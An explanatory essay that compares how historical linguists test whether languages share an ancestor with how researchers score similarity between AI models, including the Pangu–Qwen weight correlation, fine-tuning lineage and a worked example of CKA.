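# Relatedness without reconstruction: what similarity scores between AI models can show about shared ancestry

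## What does it mean for languages, or AI models, to share an ancestor?

Languages and AI models both come in families. Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and French are later forms of the Latin spoken in the Roman world. Developers made many of the language models on public platforms by copying an earlier model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and training them further. Records of descent are often missing or unreliable in both fields, so researchers compare the members of a supposed family with one another. They may hope to learn whether two languages or two models share an ancestor, or what that ancestor was like. Linguists call the second task reconstruction, and it requires much more evidence.

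Comparisons of AI models usually end in a single number. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared two language models, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5-14B. They calculated how widely the numbers spread around their mean in each of four weight matrices per layer. This gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last, and they correlated one model's curves with the other's. Most pairs of models in their sample scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, and the group concluded that Huawei had built its model from Qwen's weights.

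The number alone does not prove that accusation, since some pairs within the Qwen series also reached about 0.9. If 0.927 is too high for coincidence, the two models probably have some history in common. But a correlation is the same in both directions, so it does not show which model came first, and nobody can use it to reconstruct even one weight of a common ancestor. Historical linguists have worked on the same problem with words for two centuries.

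### Related languages and similar words

A language family is a group of languages that descend from one earlier language, called their proto-language. Campbell and Poser's *Language Classification* uses the term "genetic relationship" only for this kind of descent, not for other connections between languages. Cognates are words in different languages that come from the same word in the proto-language, such as Italian *capra* and French *chèvre* ("goat").

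Words can also resemble each other because speakers of one language borrowed them from another. Old French had words beginning with a pronounced *h*, such as *hache* ("axe"). Hall (1950), in *The Reconstruction of Proto-Romance*, declines to trace this *h* to the common ancestor. Almost all the words are absent from the eastern and southern Romance languages, and the neighbouring Germanic languages have matching ones, so borrowing from Germanic is the better explanation. Other resemblances arise by chance. Campbell's textbook *Historical Linguistics* (1998) gives the example of Kaqchikel, a Mayan language in which *mes* means "mess".

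Linguists separate cognates from accidents by looking for regular sound correspondences. A sound change normally affects every word where the sound has the same surroundings, so a match between inherited sounds recurs across many words. The *m* in Kaqchikel *mes* and English *mess* is not such a match, because the Kaqchikel words for "man", "mouse", "moon" and "mother" all begin with other sounds. Finnish *kota*, *kolme* and *kala* ("house", "three", "fish") are cognates of Hungarian *ház*, *három* and *hal*. Few people would recognize *kolme* and *három* as related by ear, but the *k* and the *h* correspond in word after word.

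Resemblance is therefore a poor guide to shared ancestry, which should concern anyone whose evidence is a similarity score. Campbell and Poser find that linguists have consistently relied on sound correspondences, grammar and basic vocabulary, such as words for body parts, close kin and low numbers, which speakers seldom borrow. Linguists can also run statistical tests on word lists, some of which shuffle the lists to see how many matches chance would produce. These tests assess whether languages are related but don't reconstruct their ancestor.

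### Four words traced back to Latin

The comparative method does give such a picture, and a small example from Campbell's textbook shows how. The table gives four words by sound rather than spelling. The symbol ʃ is the *sh* of *ship*, ɛ is the *e* of *bed*, and y is the vowel of French *tu*.

| Meaning | Italian | Spanish | Portuguese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goat | kapra | kabra | kabra | ʃɛvr |
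| dear | karo | karo | karu | ʃɛr |
| head, chief, end | kapo | kabo | kabu | ʃɛf |
| cure | kura | kura | kura | kyr |

In the first three words, French has ʃ where the other languages have k. Because this match recurs, both sounds probably come from a single sound in the ancestor. That sound was more likely k than ʃ, because k often becomes ʃ, usually by way of the *ch* in *church*, while ʃ hardly ever becomes k. An original k also requires a change only in French, whereas an original ʃ would require the same improbable change in three languages. English speakers borrowed *chief* while the French word still began with the halfway sound *ch*, and borrowed *chef* after that sound had become ʃ.

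The middle consonant of "goat" and "head" is harder to reconstruct. Italian has p, Spanish and Portuguese have b, and French has v, or f at the end of the word. Campbell chooses p, although a majority vote would favour b, because p readily becomes b between vowels, or between a vowel and r, while the reverse is rare. Spanish, Portuguese and French also belong to one branch of the family. Their agreement counts as one piece of evidence, because p became b once, in the parent of that branch, before the three separated.

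French has ʃ where the next vowel was originally a, and k where it was o or u, so the k in French "cure" is consistent with the first result. *Couleur* ("colour") and *courir* ("to run") follow the same pattern. The ancestor therefore needs only one k, which became ʃ in French only before a. If no such condition had been found, the method would have required two different consonants in the ancestor.

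The remaining sounds are easier, and the inferred words are \*kapra, \*karo, \*kapo and \*kura. The star marks a form that a linguist has inferred and not found in a record. Each modern language then follows from these forms by a few changes:

| Language | Changes in these four words | \*kapra becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | none | kapra |
| Spanish | p to b | kabra |
| Portuguese | p to b; final o to u | kabra |
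| French | k to ʃ before a; a to ɛ; p to b to v (f at the end of a word); u to y; loss of final vowels | ʃɛvr |

For most language families, the reconstruction can't be checked against a written record, because nobody wrote the proto-language down. Romance is an exception, and the Latin words are *capra* ("goat"), *carum* ("dear"), *caput* ("head") and *cura* ("cure"). The reconstructed forms for "goat" and "cure" match the Latin sound for sound. The form for "dear" lacks the final *m*, and the form for "head" lacks the final *t*, which left no trace in any of the four modern words.

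Hall compared the whole sound system and counted thousands of agreements like these. The failures also follow a pattern, because comparison cannot recover what every descendant has lost. No Romance language has kept the initial *h* of Latin or the final *m* of its longer words, so the method gives \*omine where classical authors wrote *hominem* ("man").

Some of the disagreements are evidence that written Latin, rather than the reconstruction, differs from the real ancestor. The early playwright Plautus used *cuius* ("whose") as an adjective with its own endings, as do the Romance languages of Spain and Portugal, but this was not accepted usage in Classical Latin. Hall concludes that Classical Latin was a very close sister of the real ancestor, not its parent. The comparison was also not blind, because Romance scholars know Latin before they begin. Hall admits to choosing one description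 of the vowels because it was easier to equate with the Latin ones.

Reconstructed meanings are less certain than reconstructed sounds. Latin *caput* meant "head", while Italian *capo* can mean "chief" and Spanish *cabo* means "end". Dworkin (2016) describes the *Dictionnaire Étymologique Roman*, a dictionary project that tries to reconstruct meanings as well as sounds. It assumes that a meaning widespread among the descendants was already present in the ancestor, rather than arising later in several languages independently. This assumption is risky for "head" and "chief" because speakers all over the world come up with the same metaphor.

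A reconstruction gives specific ancestral forms, rules that turn those forms into each descendant's, and predictions that new data can contradict. The predictions are the best answer to the worry about blindness. In the 1920s the linguist Leonard Bloomfield compared four Algonquian languages of North America and inferred that their ancestor had five different consonant clusters ending in k. The evidence for the fifth was thin, and each of its modern sounds also occurred in the sets for the other clusters. Bloomfield posited it anyway because he could not otherwise explain the pattern by regular sound change. Swampy Cree, a dialect that came to light later, had a distinct cluster, *htk*, in the same word element on which he had based the fifth.

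Ferdinand de Saussure had taken a similar risk with Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European languages and many of those of Iran and India. *Proto-Indo-European Phonology* recounts how he noticed that Greek verbs that seemed to differ in structure had parallel vowel alternations, and inferred that some of these verbs had once contained sounds since lost. Confirming evidence came from Hittite, an ancient language of Anatolia. The claim that Greek and Sanskrit are related would not, on its own, have predicted anything about Hittite consonants.

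### How one model descends from another

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers first set the weights to random values, called the random initialization, and then train the network by adjusting them step by step to improve its outputs. Two models are independently trained if they start from separate random initializations, even when their training data are identical.

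When a trained model processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, which is the model's representation of that input. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one input to the next. Yoon and colleagues compared statistics of weights, but many of the usual similarity scores, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare representations.

Descent enters with fine-tuning, further training that starts from an existing model's weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, define it precisely. Let θ be the existing weights and D a set of inputs x with desired outputs y. Fine-tuning starts at θ and adjusts the weights to reduce

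−Σ log p(y | x), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D,

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the desired output. The result is a new set of weights, θ′. The model with θ is the parent and the model with θ′ the child. Children of the same parent are siblings. At the root of the tree stands a base model that nobody has fine-tuned.

Inheritance is more exact in AI models than in languages. A child model starts with exactly the same weights as its parent. Hall, by contrast, considers Proto-Romance a composite of several dialects rather than a single language.

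Developers also pass traits between models in ways that do not fit a family tree. In merging, they combine the weights of two or more parent models into one. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer abilities and habits without copying any weights. The nearest parallel is borrowing between languages. Linguists can partly guard against borrowing by sticking to basic vocabulary, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be in a neural network.

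Documentation gives only partial help in tracing a model's ancestry. On Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, developers may name the base model, but Ogawa and colleagues point out that this is optional and that no mechanism exists to verify it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on the platform, using their metadata and accompanying descriptions. Members of a family resembled each other, but siblings tended to be more alike than parent and child, because fine-tuning changed many models quickly and in the same direction. These similarities were in recorded traits, not in weights or activations, but they suggest that greater similarity does not always mean closer kinship.

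Ogawa and colleagues use "reconstructing" in their title differently from historical linguists. They work out which model descends from which, within a set they assume to be complete, with no missing generations. A linguist who reconstructs Proto-Germanic infers what the missing ancestor itself was like.

For any two models A and B, the simplest possible histories are these:

| History | Common earlier weights? | Why A and B might be alike | Nearest case in languages |
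|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child: B is a fine-tuned version of A | Yes, those of A | B started as a copy of A | Latin and Italian |
| Siblings: A and B are both fine-tuned versions of C | Yes, those of C | Both started as copies of C, and their later training may be similar too | Italian and French |
| Distillation: B has its own random initialization but learned from A's outputs | No | B learned to imitate A | Borrowing |
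| Same data only: separate random initializations, same training data | No | Convergence: similar training led to similar results | The same common sound change in two languages independently |
| No known link | Unknown | Chance, convergence, or one of the histories above without a record of it | English and Kaqchikel |

Real pairs can combine several of these. Two siblings may also have learned from the outputs of the same third model, and a distilled model may have started from its teacher's own weights. The last row describes the available evidence more than a history, and a similarity score would be most useful there.

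Yoon and colleagues frame the problem as a choice between two of the possibilities: one model derives from the other, or its developers trained it from scratch. They leave out the possibility that the two models are siblings. If Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had both come from some unreleased third model, their weights might well correlate just as strongly. Nothing suggests that such a model exists, but we could not rule it out from a correlation of 0.927, and we would learn even less about what that model was like.

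## How can word lists show that two languages are related without revealing their ancestor?

Linguists who compare languages statistically usually start with a list of basic meanings. The linguist Morris Swadesh drew up the best-known lists in the 1950s, with 100 or 200 entries such as "I", "two", "eye" and "water".

Linguists use these lists in two ways that are easy to confuse. In lexicostatistics, they decide which words on the lists are cognates and count them to estimate how closely two languages are related. The count cannot show that the languages are related, because calling two words cognates already assumes a common ancestor. To test whether the languages are related at all, linguists use significance tests. They compare the words by sound, without deciding which are cognates, and estimate how often unrelated languages would look equally similar by chance.

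Kessler (2007), in *Word Similarity Metrics and Multilateral Comparison*, notes that biologists hardly ever have to ask whether the organisms they study are related. All cellular life on Earth is related, but people may have invented language more than once. AI models are more like languages in this respect, because developers start many of them from separate random initializations.

### A total needs something to compare it with

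In 1992 the linguist Donald Ringe proposed a test based on pairs of sounds that recur in words with the same meaning. *Ringe Revisited*, by Welby and Whitman, illustrates it with English and Hawaiian. On a list of 100 meanings, 8 of the English words begin with *h* and 11 of the Hawaiian words begin with *l*. By chance alone, both should be true of about 100 × 0.08 × 0.11 = 0.88 meanings. The actual number is three (*hair* and *lauoho*, *hand* and *lima*, *hear* and *lohe*). Ringe repeated this for every pair of initial sounds and counted the pairs that reached the 99th percentile of what chance would produce.

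English and German had 16 such pairs, and English and Latin had 7. Ringe took both totals as evidence of a relationship. But Welby and Whitman found 9 pairs for English and Hawaiian and 9 for English and Navajo. The totals also did not rise with the closeness of the relationship. Ojibwa, an Algonquian language, had 7 pairs with its close relative Cree and 9 with Yurok, a very distant relative.

Some of those nines are weaker than they look. By Welby and Whitman's own chart, chance would produce three or more matches of *h* and *l* about 6 per cent of the time, not 1 per cent. Welby and Whitman are still right in their main objection, shared by the linguists William Baxter and Alexis Manaster Ramer, that Ringe never worked out how large a total to expect from languages with no connection. Without that baseline, a total of 9 means little, just as a correlation between two AI models means little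 until someone has measured the correlation between models with no common history.

### The permutation test

Kessler's solution depends on the largely arbitrary link between a word's sound and its meaning. The Czech word for "tree" is *strom* and the Hebrew word is *ets*, and nobody could work out one from the other. If two languages have no historical connection, words with the same meaning should therefore sound no more alike than words with different meanings. If they do sound more alike, Kessler concludes that the languages once had some words in common, either inherited or borrowed.

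The test has five steps:

1. Write the two word lists side by side, so that each row has two words with the same meaning.
2. Choose a rule for scoring how similar two words are, and add up the scores of all the rows.
3. Shuffle one of the lists, so that the word for "foot" may now stand beside the word for "milk", and add up the scores again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. Kessler does it 100,000 times.
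5. Work out the share of shuffles that scored at least as high as the original lists. This share is the p-value.

The test is meant to reject the null hypothesis of "no connection", which is that matching the words by meaning makes no difference to the score. Shuffling does not change the sounds of either language. If both languages happen to begin many words with *k*, the original and shuffled lists will both have many accidental matches, so these matches do not lower the p-value.

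A case with five words is small enough to work out by hand. Take English *foot, night, hand, milk* and *sun* and German *Fuß, Nacht, Hand, Milch* and *Sonne*, and give one point for every row in which the first letters agree. The original lists score 5. The German words can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and the scores of these orders are as follows:

| Matching rows | Orders with this score | Chance of at least this score |
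|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1/120 = 0.008 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/120 = 0.008 |
| 3 | 10 | 11/120 = 0.092 |
| 2 | 20 | 31/120 = 0.258 |
| 1 | 45 | 76/120 = 0.633 |
| 0 | 44 | 1 |

Only one of the 120 possible orders matches all five initials, so p = 1/120. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so three matches out of five would not have been enough. The example is also biased, because it includes only words chosen for their matching initials. A fair list would have to include meanings such as "dog", which is *Hund* in German.

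The p-value would still be 1/120 if the five German words were replaced with the nonsense words *fip, nog, hul, mab* and *sek*. The calculation uses only the first letters and the order of the rows, so it cannot reveal the ancestral word for "foot" or the changes that led to *foot* and *Fuß*. The result would also be the same if German speakers had borrowed all five words from English, or the other way round. To reconstruct \*kapra for "goat", a linguist needed the rest of each word, several more languages and knowledge of which sound changes are likely.

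### Words that linguists remove first

The p-value depends on the assumption of arbitrariness, so Kessler removed words that violate it. Onomatopoeic words do so because two peoples can independently name the cuckoo after its call. Ringe excluded nursery words such as *mama* for the same reason. Grammatical words are also a problem because they tend to be short in every language, and a scoring rule that is sensitive to length would count their shortness as similarity. Kessler also cut the remaining words down to their roots, partly because a meaning expressed by a long word in one language tends to have a long word in others.

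Loanwords don't violate the assumption, since they resemble their sources for historical reasons. Kessler removed them because he was interested in descent. But an ancient loan that nobody has recognized will stay on the list and count as evidence.

All this weakens the test. Kondrak, reviewing Kessler's book *The Significance of Word Lists* (2001), points out the paradox that the more experimenters know about two languages, the more words they are likely to disqualify, and the lower their chances of a positive result.

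It is hard to see how anyone could clean up a comparison of neural networks in the same way, because a network's representation of a picture is not an arbitrary label. Two independently trained networks may both place cats nearer to dogs than to lorries, simply because cats look more like dogs. Almost every item on the list would match for this kind of reason, as words for "cuckoo" often do in unrelated languages. If we shuffled the pictures for one network, we might therefore get a tiny p-value even though the two networks have no common ancestor.

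### Fifteen languages and seven scoring rules

Kessler and Lehtonen (2006), in *Multilateral Comparison and Significance Testing of the Indo-Uralic Question*, applied the shuffle to whole groups of languages. They used eleven Indo-European languages, including Old English, Latin, Albanian and Sanskrit, and four Uralic languages (Finnish, Hungarian, Mari and Nenets). For each comparison, they chose the 100 of the 200 Swadesh meanings whose words were most likely to be old and to fit the meaning well.

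Kessler and Lehtonen measured distance rather than similarity. They gave each word's first consonant a number for the place in the mouth where speakers produce it, from 0 at the lips to 10 at the back of the throat. The distance between two words was the difference between their numbers, plus half a point if the sounds were not identical. For example, the Old English word for "child" began with the *ch* of *church* (4) and the Old High German word with *k* (9), so the distance was 5.5. They averaged these distances across the languages of each group and added up the averages for all the meanings.

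Let D be this total for words matched by meaning, and D̄ the average total after shuffling. The strength of the evidence is then

m = (D̄ − D) / D̄,

or the proportion by which matched words are closer than mismatched ones. The test detected the Indo-European family and the Uralic family but no connection between them.

Kessler then repeated the experiment with seven different scoring rules. Four of them gave these values of m:

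| What the rule compares | Germanic | Indo-European | Uralic | Indo-European with Uralic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the first consonant | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Class of the first consonant | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 (p = 0.04) |
| Classes of all consonants, in order | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 (p = 0.02) |
| Classes of all consonants, in every combination | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 (not significant) |

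Every value for Germanic, Indo-European and Uralic is statistically significant, even though the Indo-European ones are very small. Indo-European words with the same meaning were at most 13 per cent closer than random pairs under any rule that recovered the family, yet the p-value was below 0.001. A low p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the resemblance, but it doesn't measure how strong the resemblance is.

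The positive results for Indo-European with Uralic are less convincing. Both came from rules that use the linguist Aaron Dolgopolsky's sound classes, which group sounds that tend to change into one another. Dolgopolsky published the classes in a paper arguing that Indo-European and Uralic, among other families, are related, and he did not explain how he had gathered his statistics. Kessler suspects that Dolgopolsky may have unintentionally tuned the classes to these languages. Kessler also warns that researchers who are free to try one rule after another can "prove" that almost any two languages are related. Kondrak found this problem in the results of Kessler's own book, which used eight test languages, including English, Turkish, Hawaiian and Navajo. Most of the pairs with no known cognates were significantly similar under at least one rule.

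A rule based only on whether a word's first sound was voiced, as *b* is and *p* is not, made the more obvious mistake of grouping Nenets, a Uralic language of northern Russia, with the Germanic languages. Kessler regards this as the kind of chance result that a significance threshold of 0.05 allows about one time in twenty.

Linguists can't measure the rate of such accidents directly, because they have no two languages they know to be unrelated. AI researchers can measure the equivalent rate for models by training pairs from separate random initializations and counting how often a test wrongly classifies a pair as related.

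### Reconstructed words as data

The Altaic hypothesis is a harder case. Its narrow form is that the Turkic, Mongolic, and Tungusic (which includes Manchu) language families share a common ancestor. The broad form adds Korean and Japanese. Most experts agree that the three core families have too many similar words for coincidence, but disagree about whether the words were inherited or came from long contact.

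In *Significance testing of the Altaic family*, Ceolin (2019) tested the first sounds of words in Turkish, Mongolian and Manchu. Mongolian and Manchu showed significant sound correspondences. The similarity between Turkish and Mongolian was marginally significant and might be due to contact. Turkish and Manchu showed no significant similarity under any condition.

In *Permutation test applied to lexical reconstructions partially supports the Altaic linguistic macrofamily*, Kassian, Starostin and colleagues (2021) found much more than Ceolin had. They criticized Ceolin for using only first consonants and for mistakes in the word lists. For "earth", for instance, Ceolin had the Mongolian word *towrog*, which begins like Turkish *toprak* but means "dust". They also doubted that languages so far removed from a common ancestor could still show traces of it. They therefore ran their own test on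 the families' ancestors, using reconstructed lists of 110 words for Proto-Turkic, Proto-Mongolic, Proto-Tungusic and Proto-Japonic, and a list for Middle Korean, which survives in writing.

The researchers reduced each word to the classes of two consonants and counted a match only if both classes agreed. Matches in stable meanings counted for more. Kassian, Zhivlov and Starostin (2015) had earlier ranked fifty meanings by stability, with "we", "two" and "I" at the top and "night" at the bottom. After a million shuffles, the similarity was significant at the 0.01 level or better for all three pairs of core families. Japonic was significantly similar to Turkic and Tungusic but not to Mongolic. Korean was not significantly similar to any of the others after the researchers corrected for the number of pairs they tested.

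Here, "relatedness without reconstruction" means only that the test didn't require reconstructing Proto-Altaic. Linguists still had to reconstruct four younger proto-languages first, and they needed a family tree for each. Kassian, Zhivlov and Starostin call the correct tree a key condition for working out which words an ancestor had.

Decisions about the younger languages can then affect the result. Linguists disagree about whether one Proto-Japonic consonant was *d* or *y*, and the strength of the link between Japonic and Turkic depends on the answer. Kassian and colleagues ran the test both ways. They tested only one reconstruction of two disputed Proto-Turkic consonants, however. Some scholars reconstruct these as *z* and *sh*, but Kassian and colleagues reconstruct them as kinds of *r* and *l*, mainly because they correspond to *r* and *l* in Mongolic. They argue that this correspondence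 would be good evidence for their reconstruction even if the words were loans, and they may be right. But this means the Mongolic data had some influence on the Turkic list before anyone compared the two.

The individual matches are a poor starting point for reconstructing Proto-Altaic. The algorithm marked 66 pairs of words as matches across the ten comparisons. Kassian and colleagues checked them against a revised version of the main Altaic etymological dictionary, which both opponents and supporters of the hypothesis have criticized. By that standard, 11 of the 66 pairs were not cognates, and the algorithm missed 74 pairs that were. A test can therefore correctly show that two languages are related while missing more than half of the words they inherited.

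### Inheritance or contact in the far north

In *Circumpolar peoples and their languages*, Starostin, Altınışık and colleagues (2021) used the same weighted test on eight word lists from around the Arctic, most of them reconstructed. Eight lists make 28 pairs, so with the usual threshold of 0.05, one or two pairs of unrelated languages would probably test positive by chance. To prevent this, they required the strongest pair to have a p-value below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, and set slightly higher thresholds for the pairs after it.

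Two pairs passed. One was Nivkh, from the far east of Russia, and the Chukotko-Kamchatkan family to its north (p = 0.00004). The other was Yukaghir, from north-eastern Siberia, and Samoyedic, the branch of Uralic that includes Nenets (p = 0.0005). Both results are highly significant, but Starostin and colleagues explain them differently. They think Nivkh and Chukotko-Kamchatkan probably have a common ancestor, while the matching words in Yukaghir probably came from contact.

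Their argument for the second conclusion doesn't depend on the p-value. If Yukaghir were a sister of the whole Uralic family, it should have kept some Uralic words that Samoyedic has lost. But only 8 of the 43 reliable matches between Yukaghir and Uralic lack a known Samoyedic counterpart, and 2 of those 8 show sound changes typical of Samoyedic. The words therefore seem to have come from the Samoyedic branch.

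Ordinary borrowing doesn't fit well either, because it usually begins with cultural vocabulary and most of these words are basic. Starostin and colleagues suggest that a community speaking something close to Samoyedic switched to its neighbours' language but kept some of its own basic words. If so, the usual precaution against mistaking borrowing for shared ancestry, comparing only basic vocabulary, would have failed. They also found genetic links between the speakers in both cases, but these don't settle whether the languages are related, because people who intermarry may or may not come to speak related languages.

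The linguists in the group published a revised version in 2023. They had recalibrated the test on a control group, because sounds are not evenly distributed over the meanings of the Swadesh list. The same two pairs again gave the strongest results. Ceolin (2024), in *Reply to Kassian et al. (2023)*, accepted the word lists as valid data with extensive etymological work behind them, but objected to the statistics used to judge whether the similarities could be due to chance. He considered them a departure from the established methods of significance testing and proposed ways of making the results comparable.

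### Is a significant result a proof?

An older dispute about the American linguist Joseph Greenberg lies behind these tests. Greenberg classified languages by mass comparison (also called multilateral comparison). He searched the word lists and grammatical forms of many languages at once for items similar in sound and meaning, and grouped the languages accordingly. He sorted the languages of Africa into four families and later those of the Americas into three. Most specialists welcomed the African classification, but most historical linguists working on American languages rejected the American one.

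Thomason (1994), in *Hypothesis generation vs. hypothesis testing*, attributes the difference to what each field needed. Greenberg's method, she argues, is good for generating hypotheses but cannot test them. Africanists were short of good hypotheses. They still recognized a "Hamitic" group, made up of non-Bantu East African languages that had masculine and feminine gender and were spoken by cattle raisers. Greenberg's word comparisons cut across this group and suggested better ones. Specialists now accept exactly those parts of his classification that others later confirmed by the comparative method. Americanists already had plenty of hypotheses, some of which had failed when tested.

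Thomason objects that a list of similar words does not rule out accident or borrowing. Greenberg's evidence for Amerind, the largest of his American families, included an *n* in words for "I" and an *m* in words for "you". But such sounds are common in grammatical endings worldwide, and many languages have several forms for each person. Thomason lists five first-person forms in Montana Salish, three of which contain *n*, and six second-person forms, of which one contains *m* and two contain *n*. A researcher who wanted the Amerind pattern could pick the two forms that fit and ignore the rest. A search for similar words also misses cognates that no longer sound alike, such as Greek *duo* and Armenian *erku* ("two").

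Kessler and Lehtonen kept the useful part of Greenberg's approach, the comparison of many languages at once, but replaced his judgment of resemblance with a fixed rule and a shuffling test. The test estimates how often chance alone would produce such resemblances, but it does not rule out borrowing. It also does not help with Thomason's further point that languages keep diverging until no systematic trace of their common origin is left. She argues that linguists can then propose a relationship but cannot test it.

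A negative result is therefore not evidence that two languages are unrelated. Kondrak reports that Kessler considers unrelatedness impossible to show even in theory. The two disagree more about positive results. Kessler holds that extra similarity between words with the same meaning lets us conclude that the languages share some history. Kondrak holds that a positive result shows only a significant correlation between two word lists, and that the next step is to examine the words responsible. Kassian and colleagues likewise deny that a permutation test can prove descent, because it does not establish regular sound correspondences. Ringe had treated statistics as a test that a pair of languages must pass before the comparative method is worth applying.

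The disagreement is partly about the word "proof". If a linguist has chosen the list and the scoring rule in advance and removed the unsuitable words, a p-value of 0.00004 makes chance an unlikely explanation, and Kessler is right that some historical connection is then the best one. But the Yukaghir case shows how much can remain unresolved after such a result, and progress there required a study of individual words.

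### Grammar instead of words

Because words get replaced or change beyond recognition, some linguists have looked for other evidence that languages are related. Ceolin, Guardiano and colleagues argue in *At the boundaries of syntactic prehistory* (2021) that syntax can prove a historical connection even between languages with no recognizable cognates. Many linguists are sceptical because English grammar may well be more like Italian grammar than German grammar, even though English is more closely related to German.

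The group had described its method the year before. Ceolin, Guardiano and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Syntax and Deep History*, coded 69 languages of Europe and Asia by means of 94 yes-or-no questions about the structure of noun phrases. An answer is + or −, or 0 if the answers to other questions make it irrelevant. The distance between two languages is

(number of differences) / (number of differences + number of shared +),

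where questions with a 0 for either language do not count. Two languages with 4 differences and 16 shared pluses are at a distance of 4/20 = 0.2. The resulting groups matched the established families well.

These distances involve no words whose meanings could be shuffled, so the group generated artificial languages at random, within the limits its theory of grammar allows, and measured the distances between them. *Generative syntax and the linguistic prehistory of Eurasia* (2022), which applies the test to 58 languages from 15 families, gives 0.33 as the distance below which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Languages of the same family are typically below it. So are Japanese and Korean, at 0.182 (p = 0.003), the three core Altaic families, and those families together with the Finno-Ugric branch of Uralic. The average distance between the Dravidian languages, found mainly in southern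 India, and those of the north-eastern Caucasus is also below the threshold, at 0.263 (p = 0.024). Indo-European and Uralic show no connection, in line with Kessler and Lehtonen's result for words. Japanese and Korean are close in grammar, but the similarity between their words was not significant in the Altaic study.

The null hypothesis here is that two grammars are no more alike than random draws from a set of possible grammars. This is easier to reject than the claim that two languages have no common ancestor, because neighbouring languages can influence each other's grammar and unrelated languages may tend to change in the same direction. Ceolin and colleagues mention that several languages have acquired a grammatical marking of definiteness, as in English *the*, and that they know of none that has lost it. They maintain that such parallel changes hardly disturb their family trees and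 that contact disturbs them only moderately. This is more reassuring for the known families than for a link between Dravidian and the languages of the Caucasus, for which there is no independent tree to compare.

Hartmann and Walkden (2024), in *The strength of the phylogenetic signal in syntactic data*, found only a weak trace of descent in other syntactic data. They inferred a family tree from 128 grammatical properties of 121 languages, but their model failed to recover the larger and older groups. They used a public database of more superficial properties, such as whether a word like *that* can come before the clause it introduces, so the result does not directly refute the work on noun phrases. But the compilers did not design the database to study relatedness, so their expectations about families are unlikely to have influenced which properties they chose. Researchers developed the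 94 questions for classifying languages, so their expectations could have influenced the selection. The greater success of those questions may come from a better theory of grammar or from a more favourable selection.

Ceolin and colleagues also acknowledge that a single distance between two languages doesn't show which answers agreed. The distance of 0.182 between Japanese and Korean could come from 4 differences and 18 shared pluses, or from 6 and 27, and these could be anywhere in the noun phrase. If the two languages have a common ancestor, we can't tell from the distance whether it had a word for "the".

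## What does a similarity score between two neural networks measure?

To compare two neural networks, researchers give both the same inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges each network's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per unit, where a unit is a position in the layer that produces one activation for each input. Matching rows in the two tables represent the same input, but the columns don't correspond because the order of the units is arbitrary. The seventh unit of one network has no special connection to the seventh unit of the other. The layers may also differ in size, with 768 units in one and 4,096 in the other.

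In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) get round this by first comparing the inputs within each network. They measure how similar network A's representation of a cat is to its representation of a dog or a lorry, and do the same for network B. The score then measures how closely the two sets of similarities match, without pairing units of A with units of B.

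### Centered kernel alignment by hand

Let X be the table for network A and Y the table for network B, after subtracting from each column its own mean. The usual version of their measure, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX shows how far one unit of A and one unit of B rise and fall together over the inputs. The denominator does the same for each network with itself, so two identical tables score 1.

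The formula seems to compare units, but Kornblith and colleagues show that it also compares inputs. The dot product of two representations is the number we get by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding up the results. It is large when the representations point the same way. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two networks' representations of input i, then

‖YᵀX‖² = Σ (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ), summed over all pairs of inputs i and j.

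The score is therefore high when the pairs of inputs with large dot products in A also have large dot products in B.

With one unit per network and three inputs, the calculation fits in a small table:

| Input | A | A minus mean | B | B minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| lorry | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1, and the squares of each network's adjusted activations add up to 2, so CKA is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25. The ordinary correlation between the two columns is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5. When each network has a single unit, CKA is always the square of this correlation. Squaring removes the sign, so if B had given 3, 2 and 1, the correlation would have been −1 and CKA would have been 1.

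### Changes that leave the score alone

Reordering a layer's units changes only the order in which we add the terms of each dot product. Rotating all the representations together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and so preserves every dot product. Multiplying all of a network's activations by the same number changes the dot products, but it multiplies the numerator and denominator of CKA by the same factor. If B's activations in the example were ten times larger, the score would be 10² / (2 × 200), which is still 0.25.

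Networks of different widths are comparable for the same reason. With n inputs, each network has an n × n table of dot products, whether its layer has ten units or ten thousand.

Stretching some units more than others does affect CKA. Other researchers had argued that a measure should ignore this too, because the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear change to the activations it receives. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores all such changes can't distinguish between wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the inputs' representations are linearly independent, an invertible linear change can turn them into any other such set of representations, so the measure must give all such layers the same score.

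CKA was tested on ten image classifiers of the same design, each trained from a separate random initialization. The test was whether CKA would match each layer of one network to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA did so 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent for the best of the older measures based on canonical correlation. This result supports using CKA to study what networks learn, but it is a problem for studying ancestry, because CKA found these similarities between networks that had no common ancestor.

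### Counting shared neighbours

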